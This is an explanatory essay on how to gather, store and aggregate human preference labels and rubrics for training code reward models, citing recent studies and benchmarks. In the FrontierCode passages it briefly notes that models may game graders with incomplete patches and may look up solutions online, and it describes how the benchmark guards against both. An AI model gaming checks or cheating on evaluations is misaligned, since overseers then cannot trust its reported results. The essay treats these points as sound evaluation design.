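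Recording the strength of each preference separates a mild difference from a serious one. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference compared two answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better. But people use such scales differently. Annotators from one contractor mostly gave clear preferences, while those from another, who worked on the multilingual samples, more often gave slight ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the contractors had trained their annotators differently, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. It is therefore safer to compare preference strengths within one annotator's labels than between annotators.

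Written reasons are the best evidence of why reviewers disagreed, and by far the most expensive. Mokhova and colleagues estimated that an expert could explain about six choices an hour or give about 90 ratings. At their rates of pay, a rating cost roughly €0.16 and an explanation €2.50. They asked for reasons only when an expert's preference was slight. For a training set, asking whenever reviewers disagree would be more useful.

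Annotators should describe the code in their written reasons instead of relying on its label. In one published case, an expert's rating slightly favoured option B, a merge sort, but the written reason said "Option A" and then praised merge sort. Without the description, nobody could have told which option the expert meant.

Recording who gave each label and which team they belong to takes almost no effort, though a code should replace the person's name. Team membership can explain much of the disagreement. Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, asked ten Java developers who had worked on a shared codebase at JetBrains to rate 30 snippets. Their agreement on readability was 0.78, where 1 is perfect. In an earlier study by the same researchers, developers from very different companies agreed much less. The two studies measured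 agreement differently, so the comparison isn't precise, but it fits the idea that colleagues come to share conventions.

The last option is to drop pairs on which annotators disagree widely. For each pair, Wang, Zeng and colleagues keep the three labels that agree best, and remove the pair if those three still differ by more than two points. This removes many errors, but also pairs on which people have firm and opposite tastes, and it makes the remaining labels look more unanimous than the annotators were. The code pairs have an agreement score of 0.897 after filtering. Zhang and colleagues, working with the unfiltered ratings in the older HelpSteer2, measured 0.389. The two datasets used different kinds of judgement, so filtering can't explain the whole gap, but a high score for a filtered dataset is weak evidence that its annotators agreed.

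### Three ways to store a two-to-one split

The Fibonacci pair shows what each storage format keeps. Two experts preferred A, with few comments, and one preferred B, with many. A majority vote reduces this to one winner:

```json
{"pair": "fibonacci", "preferred": "A"}
```

This record would be the same if all three had chosen A. A fraction preserves the split:

```json
{"pair": "fibonacci", "share_preferring_A": 0.67, "labels": 3}
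```

Separate rows also preserve who chose what and how strongly:

```json
{"pair": "fibonacci", "annotator": "r1", "choice": "B", "rating": 5}
{"pair": "fibonacci", "annotator": "r2", "choice": "A", "rating": 1}
{"pair": "fibonacci", "annotator": "r3", "choice": "A", "rating": 1}
```

The HelpSteer3 rule would exclude this pair because its three ratings, converted to that dataset's scale, are 3, −2 and −2, a spread of five points.

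A single split vote is weak evidence of why annotators disagreed. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, notes that a two-to-one vote may only mean that one of the three annotators misread the text. If three reviewers prefer the same option in every pair but each independently picks the other by mistake 15% of the time, they will split on about 38% of pairs.

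Recording each annotator's choice in a separate row lets the developer look for patterns across pairs. If r1 chooses the more heavily commented snippet in 18 of 20 pairs, while r2 and r3 nearly always choose the other, the disagreement comes from taste. If all three disagree with the majority about equally often, with no consistent preference, error is more likely. The majority vote and the fraction of votes for each snippet don't show these patterns, but the developer can calculate both from the rows.

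When each label has its own row, a pair with five labels produces five training samples and counts for more than a pair with three, unless the developer adjusts the weights. In the three-field format, the Fibonacci rows become two samples where the version with few comments is preferred and one where the version with many is preferred, all with the same input. As with codebase fit, the input has to include whatever distinguishes the samples, such as the reviewer's team or the project's rule on comments.

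## What a single score learns from conflicting labels

An ordinary reward model takes in only the request and the outputs, even if the dataset records who gave each label. *Hidden context* is anything else that influenced a label, such as who the reviewer was, what they assumed about the task or which instructions they followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a single score fitted to labels influenced by hidden context ranks outputs by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from how much they benefit reviewers on average.

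### Why the score follows the share of wins

The *Borda count* of an output is its average chance of winning against the other outputs. If patch A beats patch B in 60% of comparisons and patch C in 80%, its Borda count is 70%. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates by their average position on the ballots.

The Bradley-Terry formula leads to this ranking in four steps:

1. Training looks for the scores that make the reviewers' choices most probable. If A's score is too low, the formula predicts fewer wins than A actually had, and raising the score improves the fit.
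2. Training therefore settles only when A's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its actual wins.
3. A higher score raises the predicted chance of winning against every opponent, so predicted wins always rise with the score.
4. The output with the larger share of actual wins must therefore have the higher score.

As an equation, the second step is:

**sum over opponents of sigmoid(score A − score opponent) = sum over opponents of P(A preferred to opponent)**

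The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen outputs and a model flexible enough to give each output whatever score fits best. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO, which skips the reward model, uses the same order to determine which outputs become more likely than they were before training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as the result of converting each reviewer's opinion of an output into a percentile among all the outputs, then averaging the percentiles. This leaves out how strongly each reviewer feels, because a reviewer who can't work with a patch and one who merely likes it least both put it near zero.

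This does no harm if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every output, because the ranking by wins then agrees with the ranking by average benefit. The two rankings can differ when people want different things and some care more than others.

### Terse code against commented code

Suppose two versions of a function pass the tests, one terse and one with explanatory comments. Three quarters of reviewers mildly prefer the terse version, with a score gap of 1. The other quarter strongly need the comments, with a score gap of 5 in favor of the commented version.

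| Reviewers | Share | Gap (terse − commented) | Chance of choosing terse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer terse code | 75% | 1 | 73.1% |
| Strongly need comments | 25% | −5 | 0.7% |
| Average | | −0.5 | 55.0% |

The terse version wins 55% of the pooled comparisons, so a single score puts it ahead by about 0.2. But averaged across reviewers, the commented version scores 0.5 higher. If every reviewer had that gap, the terse version would win only 38% of comparisons.

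The mismatch arises because the sigmoid flattens out. A reviewer with a gap of 5 already chooses the commented version more than 99% of the time, so a stronger need can barely change their choices. Raising that gap from 5 to 50 moves the average from −0.5 to −11.75 but lowers the share choosing terse code only from 55.0% to 54.8%. Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of weights. When the differences between outputs follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are an average of people's own weights, and the people with the most predictable choices count least.

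Whether the 55% verdict is wrong depends on what the developer wants. Shirali and colleagues take average benefit as the natural target, but call the choice a social and policy question. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too. For code, the answer may depend on whether the quarter who want comments need them to maintain the function or just feel strongly about style.

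With more than two outputs, a compromise can rank first even if no one strongly prefers it. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users rate long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0, and another third swap the scores for long and short. The last third rate medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Medium summaries average 1, below the 1.33 of both long and short ones, yet they win 50.3% of their comparisons with either and rank first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this is one reason models can feel like "the safe average". A code model trained on the preferences of similarly divided reviewers might learn to write a moderate number of comments, which few of them really want.

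The ranking also depends on the mix of outputs in the data. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the sampled outputs from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons. They also estimated preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions and found that changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking for 306 of them. Adding a batch of patches from a new model could therefore reorder two old patches, even if no reviewer changed their mind.

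### Three situations behind one 50% label

An even split can mean that reviewers belong to two opposed camps or that nobody cares. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, asked when the labels themselves can settle which it is. They show that three very different groups of reviewers produce the same 50% label:

| Reviewers | Choose A | Change their answer when asked again | Would answer "no preference" |
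|---|---|---|---|
| Half always want A and half always want B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Everyone picks a side, but at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If labelers fall into opposed camps, the developer should tell the model which camp it is writing for. If they have no preference, the pair is useless for training. If they choose erratically, clearer instructions or more labels may help.

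Saravanan and colleagues prove that when reviewers are anonymous and must choose, their labels reveal only the share who chose A. Asking the same reviewers again identifies lasting disagreement, and letting them decline to choose identifies a lack of preference. Both methods are needed to tell all three groups apart.

Lasting disagreement is the rate at which two different reviewers disagree on a pair, minus the rate at which one reviewer asked twice gives different answers. In the terse-code example, these rates are 49.5% and 29.8%, so about 20 points of the disagreement come from stable differences in taste. If all the reviewers had the same taste and chose terse code 55% of the time, both rates would be 49.5%.

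The proof assumes that a reviewer's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, and that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose. Reviewers who remember their answers will look more consistent than they are, so it helps to leave time between the two rounds. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, with 512 ordinary labels per pair and up to 64 repeats. Nobody will collect that many for two patches, so a developer would have to pool labels from similar pairs, such as those that differ in commenting.

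### What anonymous comparisons cannot recover

Even if a developer knows there are two camps, the labels may not show how strong each camp's preference is. The 55% label in the example could also come from a group in which everyone prefers terse code by 0.2. The average gap favours comments in the original group and terse code in this one, but the data are identical, so no method can give the right answer for both.

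Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for reviewers who always choose what they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extended it to reviewers whose choices are probabilistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If there may be two or more types of reviewer, no method can reliably find the ranking by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many there are.

Shirali and colleagues show that a developer who knows which labels came from the same person can estimate how much preferences vary and partly correct DPO for it. If a reviewer of every type labels every pair, the developer can recover the right answer exactly, but only by using just the pairs on which all the reviewers agree.

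Unanimous verdicts work because a reviewer with a strong preference is very unlikely to vote for the other version. Suppose each panel judging the two versions of the function has three reviewers who mildly prefer terse code and one who strongly needs comments. Out of 1,000 panels, about 22 would be unanimous, and the other 978 would contribute nothing. About 19 of the unanimous panels would choose the commented version and three the terse one, which matches the average preference.

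Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO. With more than three types of reviewer, any formula that trains the model directly on the labels and is sure to reach the right answer must ignore split verdicts. They suggest instead training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the pairs. This uses all the data, but the developer has to train several models and know each reviewer's type.

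They tested the unanimous method by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. With this method, the DPO model's ranking matched the true average in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. To get unanimous labels, they resampled the simulated users' answers until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real reviewers.

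### How large the loss can be

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the worst-case damage. It defines *distortion* as the best average benefit any model could give users, divided by the average benefit the trained model gives them. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means users get half the average benefit they could have had.

They assume that each user values every output between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, where β sets how reliably choices follow values. The larger β is, the less we can tell from a choice how much the user cares. The terse-code example fits β = 5, because the strongest possible preference then produces a gap of 5. If each group gets nothing from the version it likes less, the terse version has an average value of 0.15 and the commented one 0.25, so choosing terse code gives a distortion of 1.67.

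Gölz and colleagues compare reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains on a reward model's scores, with *Nash learning*, which does without a single score. Nash learning looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat on average in direct comparisons. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF in their analysis. The table evaluates their formulas for the case where training may change the model as much as it likes:

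| β | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF and DPO, upper limit on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, the worst case is about β/2 for Nash learning and somewhere between about β and about β²/4 for RLHF. When each user gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a better worst case than Nash learning's.

Real training also keeps the model close to its starting point. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under that restriction, but RLHF's worst case grows at least exponentially with β and is unbounded if the two outputs in a pair are not chosen independently.

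These bounds come from populations that Gölz and colleagues designed to make learning fail. In one, a small minority values a single output highly and the majority slightly values all the others, with the group sizes balanced so that either output is equally likely to win any comparison. In the exponential case for RLHF, most comparisons involve an output that the starting model almost never produces. The scores fit those comparisons well but are inaccurate for the outputs the model does produce. That is a good reason to compare patches like those the model already writes, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how much this would improve the guarantee.

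A worst case is possible but may not be typical. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, calculated distortion from about 3,400 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated choices that always followed the ratings, which makes the worst-case bound infinite. Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was only 1.28. Nobody has made the same measurement for code reviewers. Nash learning wouldn't help in the terse-code example, because with only two versions it also picks the one that wins 55% of the time.

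### Remedies for anonymous labels

The easiest remedy to adopt needs no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each output, where a wide range indicates hidden context. They tested this on a chat dataset with half the pairs judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. When they trained on each half separately, the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they pooled the halves without recording which was which, the figure fell to 53%. A developer could run the same check before merging labels from two teams.

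The range also allows a cautious choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues used prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. For code, the same caution would favour patches that no large group dislikes, which may again mean a compromise. The study of diverging preferences in chat found that the warning isn't very reliable for individual pairs.

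Aouad and colleagues' *sign estimator* also works with ordinary anonymous pairs. It trains the model to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, instead of matching the exact percentages. The estimator gives the right ranking if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for everyone who wants more comments than average, somebody else wants fewer by the same amount.

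The test of the sign estimator used 200 simulated people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each one was to prefer one chat answer over another. The sign estimator disagreed with the group's true average preference on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard method, even though the simulated preferences weren't symmetric. It also did better than a method that sorted users into groups by their past choices. But it may need a lot of data, because the guaranteed limit on its error halves only when the number of comparisons rises eightfold.

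The estimator doesn't fix the problem in the terse-code example, where there are many mild preferences on one side and a few strong ones on the other. It still follows the 55% majority.

In theory, response times could fix this. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard model from psychology in which a person gathers evidence until it passes a threshold. Strong preferences reach it sooner, so response time indicates how much the person cares. Under this model, the reviewers who need comments would decide in less than half the time the others take. Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once.

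The method assumes that all reviewers have the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. Echenique and colleagues tested it on synthetic data and on 98 people choosing between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. There it estimated the average preference slightly better than using choices alone did. Code is a much harder case because reviewers probably spend most of their time reading and checking, and how long that takes depends on the code's length and difficulty. Current preference datasets don't record response times, though starting to do so would take little effort.

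### Putting the context into the input

If the developer knows what separates the camps, it is simpler to add that information to the model's input. Suppose the reviewers who want comments all work on one repository and those who prefer terse code all work on another. If the input identifies the repository, the model can learn a gap of 5 in favor of comments in the first and a gap of 1 in favor of terse code in the second. Both camps then get the code they prefer, which no single ranking could achieve.

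Brodkey and colleagues do this for groups that can overlap, using one comparison per person. In the coffee study, their groups included coffee experts, parents and people who worked from home. Using group membership lowered the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. The developer must choose the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to, both during training and when the model is in use.

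One obvious way to group programmers is by experience. *DPO-F+* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to fix code and explain the fix, with different criteria for novices and experienced developers. Explanations for novices should include code to paste in and a quick way to check it, while those for experienced developers should cover automated tests and a plan for undoing the change. A language model scored the explanations against these criteria, and an explanation could count as preferred only if it also led to code that passed the tests.

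On novice exercises, Fang and colleagues' method raised the average explanation score from 3.09 to 3.79 out of 5, while ordinary DPO raised it to 3.18. On 300 real GitHub issues, their method solved 20, compared with 15 for ordinary DPO and six for the untrained model. These results don't show how much the profiles helped, because the method also added a signal for the strength of each preference. They also prepared separate data for the two settings, so they didn't test whether one model can switch styles when told who its reader is.

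A repository profile is easier to justify than a personal one, because a project's conventions apply to everyone who contributes. All three coding models tested by He and colleagues followed repository norms better with RepoNorm's checked list of norms than with general documentation of the codebase. Li gave an agent lessons drawn from a project's earlier changes, then tested it on pull requests merged later. The lessons improved a combined measure that included code style and reuse of the project's own functions, though on only one repository. Both studies gave this information to already trained agents and did not train on preference pairs, so they show that models can use it but not how well a reward model would learn from it.

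### Conflict within one team

Much of the hidden context disappears when a team labels patches for its own codebase, because the project is the same in every pair and colleagues tend to share conventions. But even maintainers of the same project often disagree.

What remains is less harmful than it may look. If everyone on the team prefers A to B, a single score ranks A higher even if some care far more than others. For each reviewer, A beats any third patch more often than B does, so A must have the larger share of wins. The score can only go wrong when reviewers disagree about which patch is better, and even then only for some splits. Here is the terse-code example for a team of ten:

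| Reviewers who strongly need comments | Average gap (terse − commented) | Share choosing terse | Score matches the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 65.9% | Yes |
| 2 | −0.2 | 58.6% | No |
| 3 | −0.8 | 51.4% | No |
| 4 | −1.4 | 44.1% | Yes |

If those reviewers had a gap of 2 instead of 5, the score would match the average for every split of the ten. So the problem arises only when a sizeable minority cares much more than the majority. In a related result, Brodkey and colleagues prove that their own method's distortion can get closer to 1 as a group comes closer to sharing one favourite output.

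A team of ten can also ask reviewers why they disagree, which no estimator can do. If two maintainers explain that they can't follow a module without comments, the lead can make comments a rule there, and everyone can label by that rule. This is safer than letting the share of wins decide, because the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. A reviewer who wants one style to win could mark its closest rival below patches they think are worse.

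Labels in a single codebase can conflict even when the same person reviews everything. A prototype and a payment system in the same repository may need different amounts of error handling. A project may also change its conventions halfway through labelling, so that labels from before and after the change contradict each other even if every reviewer followed the rules. To prevent these conflicts, the input should include the file's location and the guideline in force when the reviewer chose.

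## One overall verdict or a separate judgement for each axis

Hidden context also includes the quality a reviewer was judging. In the earlier example, patch B was easier to read and patch A fitted the codebase better. If one reviewer judges that pair on readability and another on codebase fit, their labels contradict each other, although neither has made a mistake. A developer can ask every reviewer to weigh all the axes and give one answer, or record a separate judgement for each axis and combine them later.

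### Four designs

With an overall verdict, the reviewer decides for each pair how much readability to give up for codebase fit, so nobody has to state any weights. But the labels fix that tradeoff. If readability later becomes more important to the project, the developer needs new labels.

In the second design, the developer labels each pair by criterion and names that criterion in the reward model's prompt. The worked example then becomes three samples:

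```text
Judge readability.     preferred: B   dispreferred: A
Judge codebase fit.    preferred: A   dispreferred: B
Judge scope.           preferred: A   dispreferred: B
```

The labels no longer conflict, because each belongs to a different input. Whoever uses the reward model still has to decide which patch to merge, and does so by choosing which criteria to name.

A third option is to score each patch separately on each axis and take a weighted sum of the scores. The developer sets the trade-offs after training and can use different weights for different projects.

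The fourth design is a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading a single output. Its author chooses the criteria and their weights before grading starts.

| Design | Who sets the trade-offs | When | What it takes to change them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall verdict | Each reviewer | While comparing two patches | New labels |
| Criterion named in the prompt | Whoever uses the reward model | When scoring a patch | A different prompt |
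| Separate weighted scores | The developer | After training | New weights |
| Rubric | The rubric's author | Before grading | Edited criteria or weights |

Every design except the overall verdict requires someone to name the axes in advance. A reviewer giving an overall verdict can react to a fault nobody had listed.

### Training on one criterion or on five

The best evidence on naming the criterion comes from the Themis reward models, which Paul and colleagues trained on their collection of code pairs. Each model first trained on more than 110,000 general preference pairs. The prompt named one criterion in 65% of the training samples, all five in 20%, and none in 15%.

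Paul and colleagues then retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the recipe changed. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each version gave the better code the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. The last column covers the whole benchmark, just over half of which is correctness pairs.

| Training data | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability and maintainability | Security | All pairs |
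|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria, criterion named | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 | 89.8 |
| All five criteria, none named | 90.6 | 80.8 | 91.0 | 82.1 | 91.9 | 87.9 |
| Correctness pairs only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 | 78.6 |
| Speed pairs only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 72.7 |
| Memory pairs only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| Readability pairs only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 | 72.0 |
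| Security pairs only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 | 73.4 |
| Five single-criterion models merged | 83.6 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 62.4 | 78.4 | 77.1 |

Learning to tell working code from broken code taught the model little about readability. Trained only on correctness pairs, it scored 90.3% on correctness but 62.3% on readability and maintainability. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model of the same size that is also built on Qwen3, scored 75.1% on the same readability pairs without any Themis training.

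Training on readability pairs alone brought the model to 71.1%, still below Skywork, and adding the other four criteria raised that to 86.1%. The full mixture improved security by 6.0 points and memory use by 8.3, but correctness by only 1.4 and speed by 1.0. No single-criterion model matched the full one, even on its own criterion, and Paul and colleagues conclude that learning about one kind of quality helps with the others.

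That is plausible, but the full model also had more training data. Paul and colleagues don't say they matched the single-criterion runs for size, so some of the apparent transfer may come from the extra data. Another of their experiments suggests that the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. When they trained the same model on only 50,000 pairs from all eight programming languages, about a seventh of the full collection, it still averaged 85.3%.

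The labels may also overlap. Training on correctness pairs transferred to the other criteria better than training on those criteria transferred to correctness. Paul and colleagues attribute this to commits that improve quality and change behaviour at the same time. If so, a model could get some readability pairs right by noticing a bug fix, which would raise its score on this benchmark but wouldn't help it choose the more readable of two patches that both work.

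Naming the criterion added about two points on average, and four on readability. Nearly all of that gain depended on naming a single criterion when the model scored the code. When the prompt listed all five, the full model averaged 88.2%, hardly better than the version trained without criteria. The benchmark favours naming one because each pair has a winner on only one criterion, and the prompt names that criterion. None of the pairs records which patch a maintainer would choose when readability and speed conflict, so the results don't measure how well any version handles trade-offs.

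The scores also measure accuracy on existing pairs, not improvements in the code a model writes. Paul and colleagues did not train a code-writing model on the scores. In their closest test, they had the reward models rank 40 solutions to each of a set of programming-contest problems and checked whether correct ones reached the top ten. The 8-billion-parameter Themis model did about as well as CodeScaler, a reward model of the same size specialised in correctness. That test covers only correctness, and it is still unknown whether a reward model with 86.1% accuracy on readability would lead to more readable patches.

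### Keeping the scores separate

With separate scores, developers can reuse one set of judgements for several projects by changing the weights, without relabelling anything. With the weights in the earlier example, patch A beat patch B by 2.35 to 1.55. For a repository of teaching examples, the developer might weight readability at 3 and codebase fit and scope at 0.5 each. Patch A then scores 2.65 and patch B scores 2.85, so patch B wins.

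The weights only have the effect the developer intends if the scores share a scale, and training on comparisons doesn't ensure that. A Bradley-Terry model learns large score gaps where reviewers choose consistently and small ones where they don't. Suppose a clear difference in security produces a gap of 4, because reviewers nearly always agree about it, and a clear difference in readability produces a gap of 1. Adding the raw scores with equal weights would make security count four times as much as readability. The developer might want that ratio, but it would be a result of how consistently reviewers chose.

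Paul and colleagues encountered this problem in a different form. They merged the parameters of the five single-criterion models into one model instead of adding up scores. The merged model scored 77.1%, more than ten points below the version trained on everything without criterion prompts. They think this is probably because the five models had learned very different scales. They tried penalising large scores more heavily to bring the scales together, but this lowered accuracy.

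The developer can make the scores comparable in two ways. One is to score a reference set of patches, measure the typical gap on each axis and divide that axis's scores by it, much as Go and colleagues did for their chat features. The other is to have reviewers give overall verdicts on a few hundred pairs, then use logistic regression to find the weights that best predict those verdicts. With the second method, the developer also doesn't have to guess the weights, but the result is only as good as the reviewers' agreement.

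A model can also set the weights itself, according to the request. ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model, scores an answer on several attributes and uses a small additional network to weight them. It averaged 71.8% on the Themis benchmark, but its training data differed from that of the Themis models, so the score is weak evidence about the design. Paul and colleagues argue that naming the criterion in the prompt removes the need for such separate modules. Their experiments compare prompts with merged models and with no prompts, but not with separate scores trained on the same pairs.

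### The case for rubrics

If a maintainer can write down why one patch is better, a developer may not need comparisons at all. FrontierCode makes the best case for this. Its maintainers turned their own standards for merging into criteria, including the kind of codebase fit that no Themis criterion covers. Lu and colleagues sort the criteria into six axes and use the most mechanical check available for each:

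| Axis | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Runs tests that the model hasn't seen |
| Regression safety | Runs commands that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs the project's build, lint and style checks |
| Test correctness | Runs the model's own tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files may change and by how much |
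| Code quality | Has a language model grade the change against written instructions |

Some of these checks address faults in ordinary test suites. For open-ended tasks, a tool called mutagent uses a language model to adapt the tests to a patch's function names and error messages, so that a valid patch doesn't fail over a name the model had no way to know. Running the model's tests on the old code catches tests that would pass whether or not the fix worked.

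The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers, which would stop a merge, can concern performance or scope as well as correctness. One example is the rule against splitting a warning between `LOG_WARNING()` and `std::cerr`. Non-blockers cover things like style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it meets, using the maintainer's weights.

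Lu and colleagues also have the author test the rubric for loopholes. The author first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete patch, then writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution and checks that it isn't rejected. Cognition's agent Devin looks for further loopholes. To check that the scores can separate good from middling work, the author writes four solutions meant to get different scores between 0 and 100%. Experienced reviewers then examine every task. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad patches 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro does.

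Unlike a preference pair, a rubric also gives a reason for the verdict and a score with a fixed meaning, and it eliminates order bias. The same rubric can grade any number of patches for its task, while a preference verdict covers only the two patches the reviewer saw.

FrontierCode 2.0 extends the method. Cognition drew its tasks from 55% more repositories and gave them 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that a careful programmer would infer. If the prompt reports a bug in one piece of code and a sibling piece has the same bug, for example, a thorough patch fixes both. The scores below date from 27 October 2026 and leave out models released since:

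| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These percentages are average scores, not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. Each score averages five runs, and Cognition publishes the pass rate separately, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description of the earlier version by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A run also scores zero if the model used the internet unfairly, for instance to look up the solution.

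The gap between the highest and lowest scores widened from less than 11 points on version 1.1 to almost 28 on version 2.0, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The stricter criteria may be responsible, but the tasks also grew. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, so the effects of stricter criteria and harder tasks can't be separated using these scores.

### Rubrics as training rewards

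FrontierCode measures finished models, and Lu and colleagues keep its tasks private so that they don't leak into training data. Other researchers train models on rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model judges an output against each criterion and the training program combines those judgements into one reward. This allows reinforcement learning on tasks without a single right answer, but the result depends heavily on the judge.

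According to the paper's subtitle, post-training is robust to erroneous rewards. If that holds for rubrics, an imperfect judge may be good enough for many purposes, though this depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of samples, but a judge that always scores long comments higher keeps pushing the model to write longer ones.

*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) tested rubric rewards on both maths and code. Its rubrics list reasoning errors, and a model uses them to judge whether another model's reasoning went wrong. In both fields, training on these judgements produced better results than training on a language model's judgements made without a rubric. The paper reports an advantage over the standard reward, an automatic check of the answer, only for maths. This experiment therefore gives no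 reason to replace good code tests with a rubric.

Combining correctness checks with rubrics looks more promising. A survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), describes a study that used automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the mixture beat either reward alone. The survey also covers LongTraceRL, a method that keeps the reward for a right answer and adds a rubric for the intermediate steps. The rubric can then rank answers that are all correct, as a developer must do when several patches pass. None of these experiments trained a model on maintainers' criteria for readability or codebase fit, so it is still untested whether training on FrontierCode's grading would produce better patches.

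### Hours, gaps and graders

Good rubrics take a lot of skilled work. Each FrontierCode maintainer spent more than 40 hours per task, so the first version's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours. At the CodePrefBench developers' pace of 7.8 minutes a pair, 40 hours would produce about 300 verdicts. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the 40 hours also covered writing the task, its tests and its reference solution. Still, a training set needs many different tasks, and few teams could prepare thousands of them this carefully. Language models can write rubrics much faster, but then the standard for good code also comes from a model.

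Whoever writes a rubric has to foresee the faults a patch might have, and Cognition's audits show that even experts with 40 hours miss some. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks (60% in the first version), the reference solution differs from the one the project originally merged, and the reviews often found subtle edge cases that the merged code mishandled. In one task, an auditing agent found a security vulnerability in the project's code. A reviewer comparing two patches can also overlook faults, but sees the actual code and doesn't have to imagine every way it could go wrong.

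Code quality is the axis where rubrics compete most directly with comparisons, and it is the one that FrontierCode leaves to a language model. Results from the Themis benchmark suggest some caution about this. Paul and colleagues found that reward models that write out their judgements did poorly when they scored code one output at a time, partly because their scores were too coarse. R3, a model of this kind with 8 billion parameters, gave the better code the higher score in only 43.2% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, presumably because many pairs tied. Coarse scores were an even bigger problem for models that made up their own rubrics. FrontierCode's graders have an easier task, since a maintainer has specified exactly what to look for.

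Rubrics don't remove the need for comparisons either. Lu and colleagues note that a unit test can be checked against solutions known to be right or wrong, but two working patches may differ on every quality criterion. They therefore test a rubric by comparing solutions within a group and checking that the better ones score higher.

Suppose a maintainer ranks four patches from best to worst as P, Q, R and S, and the rubric gives them 90, 60, 75 and 20. The rubric wrongly places R above Q. The maintainer explains that R adds a new configuration setting for something the project can already configure. No criterion covers that, so the rubric's author adds one. If a criterion already covered it, the author would raise its weight instead.

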